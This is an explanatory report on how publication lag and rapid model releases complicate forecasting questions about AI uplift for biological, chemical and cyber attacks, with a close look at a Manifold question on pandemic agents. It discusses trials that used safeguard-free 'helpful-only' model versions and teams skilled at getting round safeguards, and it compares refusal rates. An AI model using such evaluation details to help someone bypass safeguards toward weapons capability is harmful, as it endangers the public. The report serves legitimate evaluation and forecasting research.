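# Publication lag and model turnover in forecasting questions about AI uplift

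## Uplift studies, forecasting questions and the dates that must line up

In forecasting questions about AI uplift, people estimate the probability that AI gives real help to someone attempting a biological, chemical or cyber attack. "Uplift" means the improvement in what people can do with an AI model, compared with similar people who have only other resources, usually the internet. The most direct evidence comes from experiments with human participants, which take months to run and publish. Companies often replace their frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, faster than that. A question can therefore reach its deadline before anyone has published an answer, or the answer can be about a model that is no longer current.

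### How an uplift study works

An uplift study compares people with and without access to an AI model on the same tasks. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group that may use the model or to a control group that may not. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, says the control group normally has basic internet access. Random assignment should make the groups roughly alike in skill and motivation, so a clear difference in their results points to the model as the cause.

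If 30 out of 100 people finish a task with the model and 20 out of 100 finish it without, the uplift is 10 percentage points or, as a ratio, 30/20 = 1.5. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio and write it as U = HAI/H, where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H that of people alone. A ratio of 1 means the AI didn't help. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio has no finite value, and they treat this as a warning that the model has made something newly possible.

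Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they set harmless tasks that require similar skills. Some tasks are done on paper or on a screen, and others in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle cells, DNA and chemicals.

A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of questions or tasks for the model itself. Anyone with access to a new model can run the same benchmark and compare the scores. The score shows what the model can answer, but not whether a novice could turn those answers into a working procedure. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One said of reviewers asking for results on another model, "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run." The team would have to recruit new participants.

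Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. They would use results from older models to fit an equation of the form U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + …, in which U is uplift, each BM is a benchmark score and each β is the change in uplift associated with a change in that score. Researchers could then keep human trials for spot checks. The estimate would come quickly, but it would rest on trials of older models, and a forecasting question about measured uplift still couldn't be resolved until a trial was done.

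*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several competing uses of the word "uplift". The UK's AI Safety Institute has used it for studies of how bad actors might use AI, researchers at the think tank RAND for any gain in human performance, and OpenAI for changes in a model's performance from one version to the next. Studies of uplift in OpenAI's sense need no human participants, so a question that leaves the word undefined could resolve on the wrong kind of evidence.

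### Why the results arrive late

Most of the work in an uplift study happens before and after the testing. The team first designs its tasks and tries them out on a small group. An ethics board has to approve the plan before the team recruits participants. Testing may take hours for a written exercise or weeks for laboratory work. Graders then score the results, ideally without knowing who had access to the model, and the team analyses the data and writes up the findings. Someone also has to check whether the write-up would help an attacker.

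METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a first-hand account of a wet-lab trial in 2025. Four people did dedicated work on the trial for over a year, and AI companies launched four new frontier models while it ran. Some of that time went into doing something new, and later trials should go faster, according to the account. But companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so a trial of this kind would have to become much faster to fit in that gap.

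Some results are never published. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed discussed 16 studies. Researchers had published nine, had four under review, and did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. The sample is small, and the studies covered medicine and software as well as weapons risks, so the proportion is a rough guide at best. Extending the deadline would not help a forecasting question that depended on one of those three. One interviewee suggested advisory boards that would review the hazards of a write-up. Paskov and colleagues also discuss tiered access, in which vetted readers see more detail than the public. That would help governments, but a forecasting site could hardly resolve a public question using a document that its users are not allowed to read.

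The comparison group also changes over time. Search engines now include AI features, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out, and control participants can open a commercial chatbot at home after the session. The "internet only" condition therefore differs from what it was a few years ago, and two studies with the same design can measure uplift against different baselines.

### How a forecasting question works

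A forecasting question describes a future event precisely enough that strangers can later agree on whether it happened. Forecasters enter probabilities, and the platform scores them once the question has an official answer, called the resolution. On Metaculus, a large forecasting site, the resolution criteria determine how a question is resolved, and the background section only gives context. Metaculus likens the criteria to a legal contract.

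Every question also has administrative dates for when it opens, when it closes to new forecasts, and roughly when the site expects to resolve it. The deadline is a separate date, by which the event must occur or the evidence for it must appear for the question to resolve YES. Metaculus requires writers to state it in the question's text.

On Metaculus, the site's administrators apply the resolution criteria, except on a few questions of special importance, where a named individual or panel does. On Manifold, a prediction market, the person who created the question normally resolves it, and moderators step in when that person is inactive. Metaculus rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it judges them important enough. Tracing exactly which version of a model a study used can take longer than that.

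A question with two possible answers resolves YES or NO, and other questions resolve to a number or a date. When there is no fair answer, Metaculus resolves the question as "Ambiguous" if the facts are unclear, or "Annulled" if the facts are clear but the wording or an assumption behind it has failed. For example, a question might assume the release of a model that the company then cancels. Other sites use "N/A". The forecasts go unscored in all these cases, so "annulled" can serve as the general word.

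If nobody has published anything by the deadline, the resolution depends on whether the question is about the event or the evidence. "Will anyone publish a study by 31 October that shows uplift?" resolves NO. "Will any model give novices uplift by 31 October?" is harder to resolve. Under the Metaculus rules, a question can be Ambiguous if the available material does not address it, but a heavy burden of proof also makes some questions more likely to resolve NO. A NO may therefore mean that researchers looked and found no uplift, or only that they had not finished.

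The same gap between event and evidence occurs in forecasting questions unrelated to AI. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a question about a North Korean missile launch. The launch took place, but that was not enough to settle the question because the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense.

One partial remedy is a grace period, which gives evidence about events before the deadline extra time to appear and count. Question writers can also choose what to ask about. A model-specific question concerns one named model, and a study-specific question concerns the result of one named study that is planned, under way or not yet published. A rolling question is repeated at fixed intervals, each time about the models then current.

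### Five dates on one timeline

Whether a study can answer a forecasting question depends on five dates: when the model is released, when it is tested, when the result is published, when the model's successor is released, and the question's deadline. In a hypothetical example, a company has a model named Alder 1, and forecasters are asked, "Will a study published by 31 October show that a frontier model gives novices uplift on this laboratory task?"

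| Date | What happens | Which date it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The company releases Alder 1 | Model release |
| 1 April to 31 May | Participants use Alder 1 in an uplift study | Testing |
| 1 August | The company releases Alder 2 | Release of the successor |
| 31 October | The time allowed by the question runs out | Question deadline |
| 15 December | The researchers publish, and report uplift | Publication |

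The question resolves NO, although the testing that showed uplift ended five months before the deadline. The publication lag, from the end of testing to the public appearance of the result, is six and a half months. The model age, from the release of Alder 1 to publication, is ten and a half months. Alder 1 was superseded for the last four and a half of those months, meaning that its maker had released a successor in the same family. The question would have resolved YES on the same facts if it had required only that testing end by 31 October, with a three-month grace period for publication. If it had been about the company's newest model on 31 October, the study could not have been used to resolve it, because that model was Alder 2.

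Real successors can come sooner. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the day Axios published *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The company's document for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, is dated 1 September, twelve weeks later. An eight-week trial that began on launch day would have left four weeks for grading, analysis and publication before the successor arrived.

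The order of the dates can also differ from the table. Companies often test a model before they release it and publish the results on release day, so the model age is zero. Public access can change after release. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after the launch and later restored it, so a question about "publicly available" models needs to specify a date.

Three hazards recur in questions of this kind:

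- The deadline passes before the evidence appears. The Alder question resolves NO on 31 October, and the study that would have made it YES comes out on 15 December.
- It is unclear which model the result describes. The researchers write that participants used "Alder", and the company changed the model behind that name in the middle of May.
- The tested version had different safeguards from the public one. Participants used a copy of Alder 1 that answered everything, while the public copy refuses requests about dangerous biology.

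### Which model a result describes

A company can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. A snapshot is one fixed, dated build of a model, but users of a chat application usually see only the product name. The company can also alter the standing instructions, filters and tools around the model without announcing it. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that what seemed to be the same model had begun to refuse many more requests, and that the team could no longer access the earlier snapshot.

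How much this damages a study depends on who receives the update. If everyone in the AI group gets it at the same time, the comparison with the control group can still be valid, but the result describes a system that changed over some weeks, not a single model. If only some participants get it, the group has not all received the same treatment. Researchers can guard against both problems by "pinning" a version, which means arranging for the provider to keep it unchanged until the study ends. Even then, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration.

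The same model snapshot can be released with different safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Some are trained into the model, teaching it to refuse. Others are external, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests or answers. Axios reported at the launch of Fable 5 that it also handed certain requests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a less capable model. A model's underlying capability is what it can do without any of these safeguards.

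Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that a product's name can be a poor guide to its capabilities. The two products have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, is for vetted people and organisations. Testers also used a "helpful-only" version, Anthropic's term for one with some or all of the safeguards removed. Refusals would otherwise have lowered scores in uplift trials and similar tests.

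A trial of the public version measures the help an ordinary user can get, while a trial with safeguards off measures the help available to someone who gets past them. Readers may struggle to tell which version produced a given result. In its summary of findings, Anthropic attributed its risk evaluations to the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but in the detailed account it wrote that participants in the human-run tests generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. A forecasting question that names only "Claude Fable 5.1" leaves the resolver to decide whether those tests count.

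## How far published studies trail the newest models

A study that identifies its model exactly can still describe one that better models have overtaken. Two audits published in 2026 measured how often this happens in AI evaluations in general, so they give a rough expectation for uplift studies, whose dates are harder to establish.

### The gap in capability

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the models that researchers tested with the best models they could have tested. They searched OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research papers, for work on language models dated between January 2022 and the start of April 2026, and found 112,303 candidate records. They kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding, and reported a numerical result. They used a language model to sort the records and extract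 the data, and checked a sample by hand.

To rank the models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a score of 150. For each paper they calculated:

gap = score of the best publicly available model on the testing date − score of the best model in the paper

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released nine months earlier. The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. The best available models gained about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models in papers were also improving, by perhaps 8 points a year.

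This gap is measured at the time of testing. Writing and review take additional months, so the tested models are even further behind the newest ones when the paper is published.

Most of the testing dates are assumptions, however. Only 18.4% of the full texts that the researchers could analyse state when testing took place. For the other papers, they assumed it happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The median gap rose to 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 when they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers that state a testing date and whose model has a score, the median gap was 3.52 points. That figure uses reported dates, but researchers who report their dates may also choose their models with more care.

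The gap is therefore real, but its size is uncertain. At 12.5 points a year, a gap of 3.52 to 14.84 points corresponds to about three to fourteen months of progress.

The missing dates can also make forecasting questions hard to resolve. If a question requires testing to end by a deadline, the resolver needs a study that gives the date, and about four in five of these papers don't.

Gringras and Salahshoor trace the gap to three causes, which they report separately:

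- **Time.** Researchers tested an older model after a better one had come out.
- **Tier.** Companies often sell a cheaper, weaker model alongside their best one, and researchers tested the cheaper one. An example is GPT-4o mini, at a time when GPT-4o was available.
- **Settings.** The paper doesn't say how the researchers ran the model. Among full texts that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% say whether it was on. Among abstracts, 2.2% do.

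The figure for tier depends heavily on the release date used for GPT-4. The median difference was 12.63 points in the 4,014 papers where a stronger model from the same family, released within 90 days of the tested one, was available. Most of these papers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when they could have used GPT-4, and the snapshot dates of those two models are exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4, 14 March 2023, makes the gap 91 days and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

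An uplift trial can fall behind the newest models if the team starts with an old model, gives participants the free version, or switches off web search without reporting it.

The audit cannot show that any particular result would change with a newer model. It excludes papers that tested only unreleased models, which leaves out many trials that companies run before a launch. It treats papers that identify their model only as "ChatGPT" as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers instead guessed the model from the date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points. Controlled trials with people are rare in this literature. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a review by Chen and colleagues that found nineteen prospective randomised trials among 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine.

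### The age of the models in days

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, used a simpler measure, the age in days of the newest model in each study, counted from its release. Iacono hand-picked 40 studies published between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026 to cover a wide range of tasks and publication types.

| Type of publication | Number of studies | Median model age |
|---|---|---|
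| Journal articles | 25 | 395 days |
| Preprints | 14 | 56 days |
| Laboratory report | 1 | 49 days |
| All | 40 | 281 days |

Preprints are papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review, which helps to explain why their models were newer. Even so, the newest models tested in three preprints posted on 15 July 2026 were between 455 and 722 days old. The newest model in one journal study was about 287 days old at publication, even though the study appeared only three days after acceptance.

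In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the tested model families had a successor by the time of publication. Three had clearly rerun some of their tests on a newer model. Only seven identified the model by a dated snapshot or something equally precise, so in most cases a resolver could not have determined exactly which model produced the result.

These 40 studies are too few and too deliberately chosen to show how common any of this is. One person coded them, with help from an AI model. The ages are approximate because Iacono counted from the newest model in each study, even if most of the experiment used an older one, and because a product name such as "ChatGPT" can hide a later update. A larger audit by Bin Tareaf and colleagues (2026) points in the same direction. It covered 11,628 entries on language models in medicine from PubMed, a catalogue of medical research papers. Gringras and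 Salahshoor report that, in the audit, the time from a model's release to a study's publication was growing.

A claim based on an old model is not necessarily out of date. Iacono uses the term "claim currency" for how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after the models have changed. Suppose GPT-4o scored 68% on a test in September 2024. That will always be true of GPT-4o on that date, but a paper's claim that "large language models" score 68% can become wrong with the next release. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general.

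Iacono expects claims about what current systems can do, or refuse to do, to go out of date quickly. Findings about how people learn, or how much they trust AI, should last longer. Nobody has tested this proposal yet, and uplift results fit both categories because they depend on the model and on the people using it.

An old study that found no uplift is weaker evidence about today's models than an old study that found uplift. A newer model may be good enough to change a negative result, but if the tested model did provide uplift, more capable successors can probably provide at least as much, unless their safeguards block it.

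Researchers also keep citing old results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, includes OpenAI's study of GPT-4, a model that was three and a half years old by then. The review names the model, so readers can allow for its age.

### How often new models appear

Release dates given in the two audits show how little time a trial has. Between 24 April and 16 July 2026, a period of twelve weeks, six companies brought out at least eight models:

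| Company | Models and dates in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 for developers (24 April), GPT-5.6 (9 July) |
| DeepSeek | V4 Preview (24 April) |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May) |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (9 June), Claude Sonnet 5 (30 June) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (16 July) |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 (16 July) |

GPT-5.6 followed GPT-5.5 after eleven weeks, about as quickly as Claude Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5. An eight-week trial of GPT-5.5 would again have left only about three weeks for the rest of the study before GPT-5.6 came out.

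The number of releases is only a rough guide to how much has changed, because some of these models are cheaper versions that did not advance the frontier.

### The uplift studies themselves

For the pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. Participants had to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria, grow the bacteria, and get them to produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. This took about three days. Everyone had two attempts, and an expert helped those who got stuck.

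On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all the steps, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. Laboratory analysis then confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. The uplift ratio is 3, 1.3 or 1.5, depending on the result used. Even the largest difference, on the first attempt, is weak evidence, because with groups this small, chance alone would give the AI group a lead at least that large about one time in four.

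The paper is dated 15 December 2025 and gives no dates for the testing. The team encouraged participants to use ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, so the testing probably happened after that. OpenAI said at the launch that the mode ran on a version of o3, a later model than o1, so some of the help may have come from a model not named in the paper.

Romero-Severson and colleagues had already changed their setup once. In early trials, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, and it kept telling them to press a red button their equipment did not have. The team concludes that trials like theirs take too long to repeat for every new model.

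Two further trials came out in the second half of 2026. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that Amazon ran with 527 participants on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. In each area, one group planned a hypothetical attack with the model and another with an ordinary search engine. A third group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

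Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological part of the study met this standard. In the chemical part, which had about 45 people in each group, the model helped participants improve the operational side of existing plans, but not the science.

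The study does not include the model's name or any testing dates, so it could not be used to resolve a question about a particular model. Amazon added safeguards to the version that gave radiological uplift before deploying it, and the safeguarded version stayed below the thresholds in a second round of tests.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, includes a much smaller trial. Ten people without a science background used a pre-launch version of Beam, the company's new model, and ten used Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, with no access to a laboratory. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points.

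The trial had no internet-only group, so it compared two models but did not measure uplift. It does limit how large the uplift could be, because if nobody can score below zero, neither model can have raised its group's mean score by more than the mean itself. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help, which is a lot to infer from 20 people and one virus. The company is also in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models.

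Searches of preprints found no controlled trial of cyber attacks that compared people with and without AI, although a company may have published one in its own documents. The nearest match, *Helpful or Harmful?* (June 2026), concerns defence. Its participants repaired vulnerable code, twice with an AI assistant and twice without, and had up to 30 minutes for each repair. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed people who used AI in a hacking contest. It examines how their experience with AI affected their scores, rather than comparing scores with and without AI. For now, a question about measured uplift in cyber attacks should allow for the possibility that no suitable study will appear.

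### The dates side by side

The table adds four earlier studies. RAND and OpenAI each published one in 2024. In February 2026, the research organisation Active Site published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, an eight-week wet-lab trial with 153 participants. That same month, the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a study of computer-based biology tasks. For testing dates marked "by", the only certainty is that testing took place before publication.

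| Study | Models | Model release | Testing | Publication | Model age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Unnamed | By summer 2023 | About summer 2023 | January 2024 | At least 4 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, including a research version | 14 March 2023 | By January 2024 | 31 January 2024 | 10½ months |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, Los Alamos | o1 | December 2024 | By December 2025 | 15 December 2025 | 12 months |
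| Active Site | Several | By mid-2025 | Eight weeks in mid-2025 | February 2026 | About 6 months or more |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Opus 4 and others | March to May 2025 for the three named | By February 2026 | February 2026 | 9 to 11 months for the three named |
| Gupta and colleagues, Amazon | Unnamed | Undisclosed | Before the model's release | July 2026 | Unknown |
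| Reflection AI | Beam and Kimi K3 | November 2026 and 16 July 2026 | Between July and November 2026 | November 2026 | About zero and 4 months |

In the studies published before July 2026 for which an exact model age can be calculated, the models were 9 to 12 months old. That is close to the median of 281 days in Iacono's audit but well above the 56 days for preprints, even though the Los Alamos and Scale AI studies both came out as preprints. The difference probably comes from the time it takes to recruit people, test them and grade their work, since peer review cannot explain it.

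Companies that test their own models before launch can avoid most of this delay. Reflection AI did so with Beam, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, in a trial with eight to ten people per group. Outsiders usually can't start until the model is released, so the most current results tend to come from small trials run by the company that wants to release the model.

The publication lag is harder to calculate. RAND and Active Site date their models or testing only to a season or part of a year, and the dates for the other studies are uncertain by months or more.

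### What six months of delay means now

Suppose a team finishes testing the best available model on 1 December 2026 and publishes 180 days later, on 30 May 2027. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best model on publication day would be ahead of the tested one by:

14 × 180/365 ≈ 7 points

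That is nearly the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, mostly in software. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), published in November, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Over six months the time horizon would grow by a factor of:

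2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

If the tested model could handle eight-hour tasks, the best model on publication day would handle tasks of about 25 hours. With a delay of twelve months, the age of the model in the Los Alamos pilot, the gap would be 14 points on the index and a factor of about 10 in task length. Both calculations assume that recent trends continue.

Neither figure can be converted into uplift. The index combines many benchmarks, so a gain of 7 points could come mostly from mathematics or coding. METR's tasks are largely software tasks that the model does by itself. Uplift depends on what a person manages to do with the model's help, and that person may still lack the practical skills for laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that recent studies found much more uplift on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory.

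The task can also limit the measured uplift. In the Los Alamos pilot, 60% of the control group had succeeded by the end of the second attempt. If everyone with AI had succeeded, the uplift ratio would have been 100/60, or about 1.7, so even a model that could complete much longer software tasks could not have tripled the success rate.

A more capable model may also give users less help if its safeguards make it refuse more requests. When Reflection AI tested models on a set of high-risk biology prompts, Beam refused 64.6% of them, while Kimi K3 and most of the other models refused 35.9% or fewer. Yet Beam and Kimi K3 scored almost the same on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, at 61% and 60%. The knowledge scores alone would not have revealed the difference in refusals, which would have affected what users could get from each model.

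Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running a few large trials to find the exact steps at which AI helps people, then turning those steps into a benchmark for each new model. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly propose estimating uplift from benchmark scores.

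## A question about pandemic agents that closed in June 2025

Several of these problems affected a small question on Manifold, *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access to pandemic agents?* Closed-source LLMs are large language models whose makers keep the weights private, and pandemic agents are pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The question's author worked for SecureBio, though not on its evaluations of AI models, and wanted to know whether new research would overturn two studies from early 2024.

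In early April 2025, the market's probability of YES was 63%. Only ten people had traded, using play money, so the figure is weak evidence of what specialists believed. A search for the final resolution found only copies of the page from that month, when the market was still open. How the market resolved is therefore unknown, but there is enough public evidence to work out how it should have resolved.

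### The RAND study

In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 12 teams of three researchers to role-play attackers planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, another had the internet and a model labeled LLM A, and the third had the internet and a model labeled LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours.

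Eight experts graded the written plans, four for the biology and four for the practical operation, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined the two grades into one score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This gives a lower score to a plan with uneven grades. Grades of 3 and 3 give a viability of 3, while grades of 5 and 1 give 2.2, although both pairs have an ordinary average of 3.

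| Access | Mean viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and LLM A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both LLM groups together | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models had no effect. None of the three p-values is close to the usual 0.05 threshold, and none of the plans reached the part of the scale labelled "satisfactory".

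With so few teams, the study could have detected only a large effect, of about one point on the scale. Mouton and colleagues estimate that confirming a difference of 0.22 would have required a sample ten times as large. A team's make-up also seems to have mattered more than its access to a model. The best plan, with a score of 5.24, came from an extra team that was skilled at getting round safeguards but took its ideas mainly from academic papers. That score is probably too high, because only four experts graded the plan and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

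RAND did not name the two models, so that readers would not draw conclusions about particular products. Both were available in summer 2023 and had their safeguards on. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more, but its users lost time on repeated attempts and on checking its answers. The scores therefore reflect the models' refusals as well as their knowledge, and the study cannot show how the teams would have done without the safeguards.

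The chat excerpts that RAND printed date from 16 August to 22 September 2023. Testing therefore ended no earlier than 22 September, so the publication lag was at most a little over four months.

### The OpenAI study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, describes a larger experiment, with individuals instead of teams. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4.

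Each participant completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody would learn the whole process for any one agent. Participants had five hours and typically needed about three. An outside specialist graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second specialist checked the grades.

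On a ten-point scale, the people with GPT-4 did slightly better:

| Measure | Gain for experts | Gain for students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers make this correction because running many tests makes it likely that some difference will appear by chance. If OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, the difference would have been significant. OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" was therefore less firmly negative than RAND's.

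The experts also used a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version. A text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The experts' larger gain could come from their knowledge, the missing safeguards, or both. OpenAI would have needed to give students the research version or experts the standard one to separate these effects.

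Unlike RAND, OpenAI specified that the standard version was equivalent to the snapshot gpt-4-0613. The number refers to 13 June 2023, so the snapshot was 232 days old when the study appeared. OpenAI had introduced a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023.

In March, Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both teams might have overstated their conclusions. RAND, for example, had tested only whether people could produce a plan, but announced a conclusion about the risk of an attack. This affects a question that uses these conclusions as its baseline, because a later team could reach a different conclusion just by wording its own more carefully.

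### What the question required

The question would resolve YES if a "similar report" found that participants with an LLM got "far easier access" to pandemic agents than participants without one. It would resolve NO if a similar report found little change from the RAND and OpenAI conclusions, and N/A if no similar report appeared. The author used "access" to mean a theoretical plan that experts in biology or virology judged workable, so participants didn't have to obtain a pathogen.

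The criteria require a report, although the title is about what models do for people. A model that greatly increased access to pandemic agents in May 2025 would have counted only if someone had tested it and published the result within weeks.

The author avoided the problem of model identity by naming no model or snapshot in the criteria. A study of any closed model could count, even if a successor had already come out. RAND had tested models with safeguards on, and OpenAI's experts had used one without them, so either kind fits the word "similar". But a study of a weak or outdated model could resolve the question NO while a newer model was giving people real help.

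The wording doesn't cover anything between "far easier" and "little change", and it has no rule for two reports that disagree. The author promised to ask Jeff Kaufman and Jasper Goetting about ambiguous cases and go with the majority.

The N/A option also means that the 63% represents the chance of YES given that a similar report appears. Traders neither gain nor lose if the author annuls a question, so they can ignore that possibility. A trader who expected uplift but doubted that anyone would publish in time had no reason to bet on NO.

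### What was public by the deadline

These are the main dates in 2025 and 2026:

| Date | Event | Days from the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic publishes its trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 126 before |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic publishes its trial of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 39 before |
| 26 June 2025 | Active Site's wet-lab trial begins | 4 before |
| 30 June 2025 | The question's deadline | 0 |
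| 5 September 2025 | Anthropic compares its trials with the earlier research | 67 after |
| 18 February 2026 | Active Site publishes its results | 233 after |

A commenter on Manifold suggested that even earlier evidence might be enough, pointing to the system card for OpenAI's o1 models, the document in which the company described its tests of them. In a test run before OpenAI added safeguards, experts with doctorates compared the models' answers to long questions about biological risk with answers written by other experts. They preferred o1-preview's answers for accuracy 72% of the time and those of the smaller o1-mini 67% of the time. OpenAI raised its risk rating from low to medium, concluding that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not enable non-experts to create one.

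The commenter thought that help for experts might already satisfy the criteria, since half of OpenAI's earlier participants were experts. But nobody in the o1 test used a model to complete a task, so the test did not measure uplift. Good answers from a model do not guarantee uplift. For example, one of RAND's teams with LLM B thought that having to check the model's information might cancel out the benefit.

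The same objection applies to benchmarks, which were much more plentiful. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* describes how models went from mostly below expert level on biology tests in early 2023 to clearly above it. The forecasting question could have resolved early if it had accepted benchmark scores, but it required a comparison between people with and without an LLM.

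#### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes two trials of that kind that Anthropic had run. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. In one trial, novices with a model did somewhat better than people without one, but no participant in either group produced a convincing plan free of critical failures, meaning mistakes that would make it fail in practice.

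According to Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, from March 2025, outside participants used two preview versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of them built to refuse less. Anthropic's own employees used either another preview or the public version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No participant used the released version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would have complicated a question about that model, as with Fable 5.1, but the Manifold question accepted any closed model.

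The reported size of the uplift also changed. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the system card's figure as about 2.1 times. Three months later, Anthropic put the model's uplift at 1.53 times, after the consulting firm Deloitte updated the grading rubric. If both figures refer to the same trial, a question with a threshold of 2 could have resolved YES in February and NO in May, even without new participants.

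When the market stood at 63% in April, the closest match to the criteria was two trials that showed some uplift but produced no workable plan. That favoured NO, so the traders who bought YES were probably betting on the next model. They had some reason to, because Anthropic had written in February that its next model might well need the stronger protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons capable of mass harm.

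#### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released the next model on 22 May. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial with groups of eight to ten people, who had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude with extended reasoning and research tools but no safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

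| Group | Mean score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
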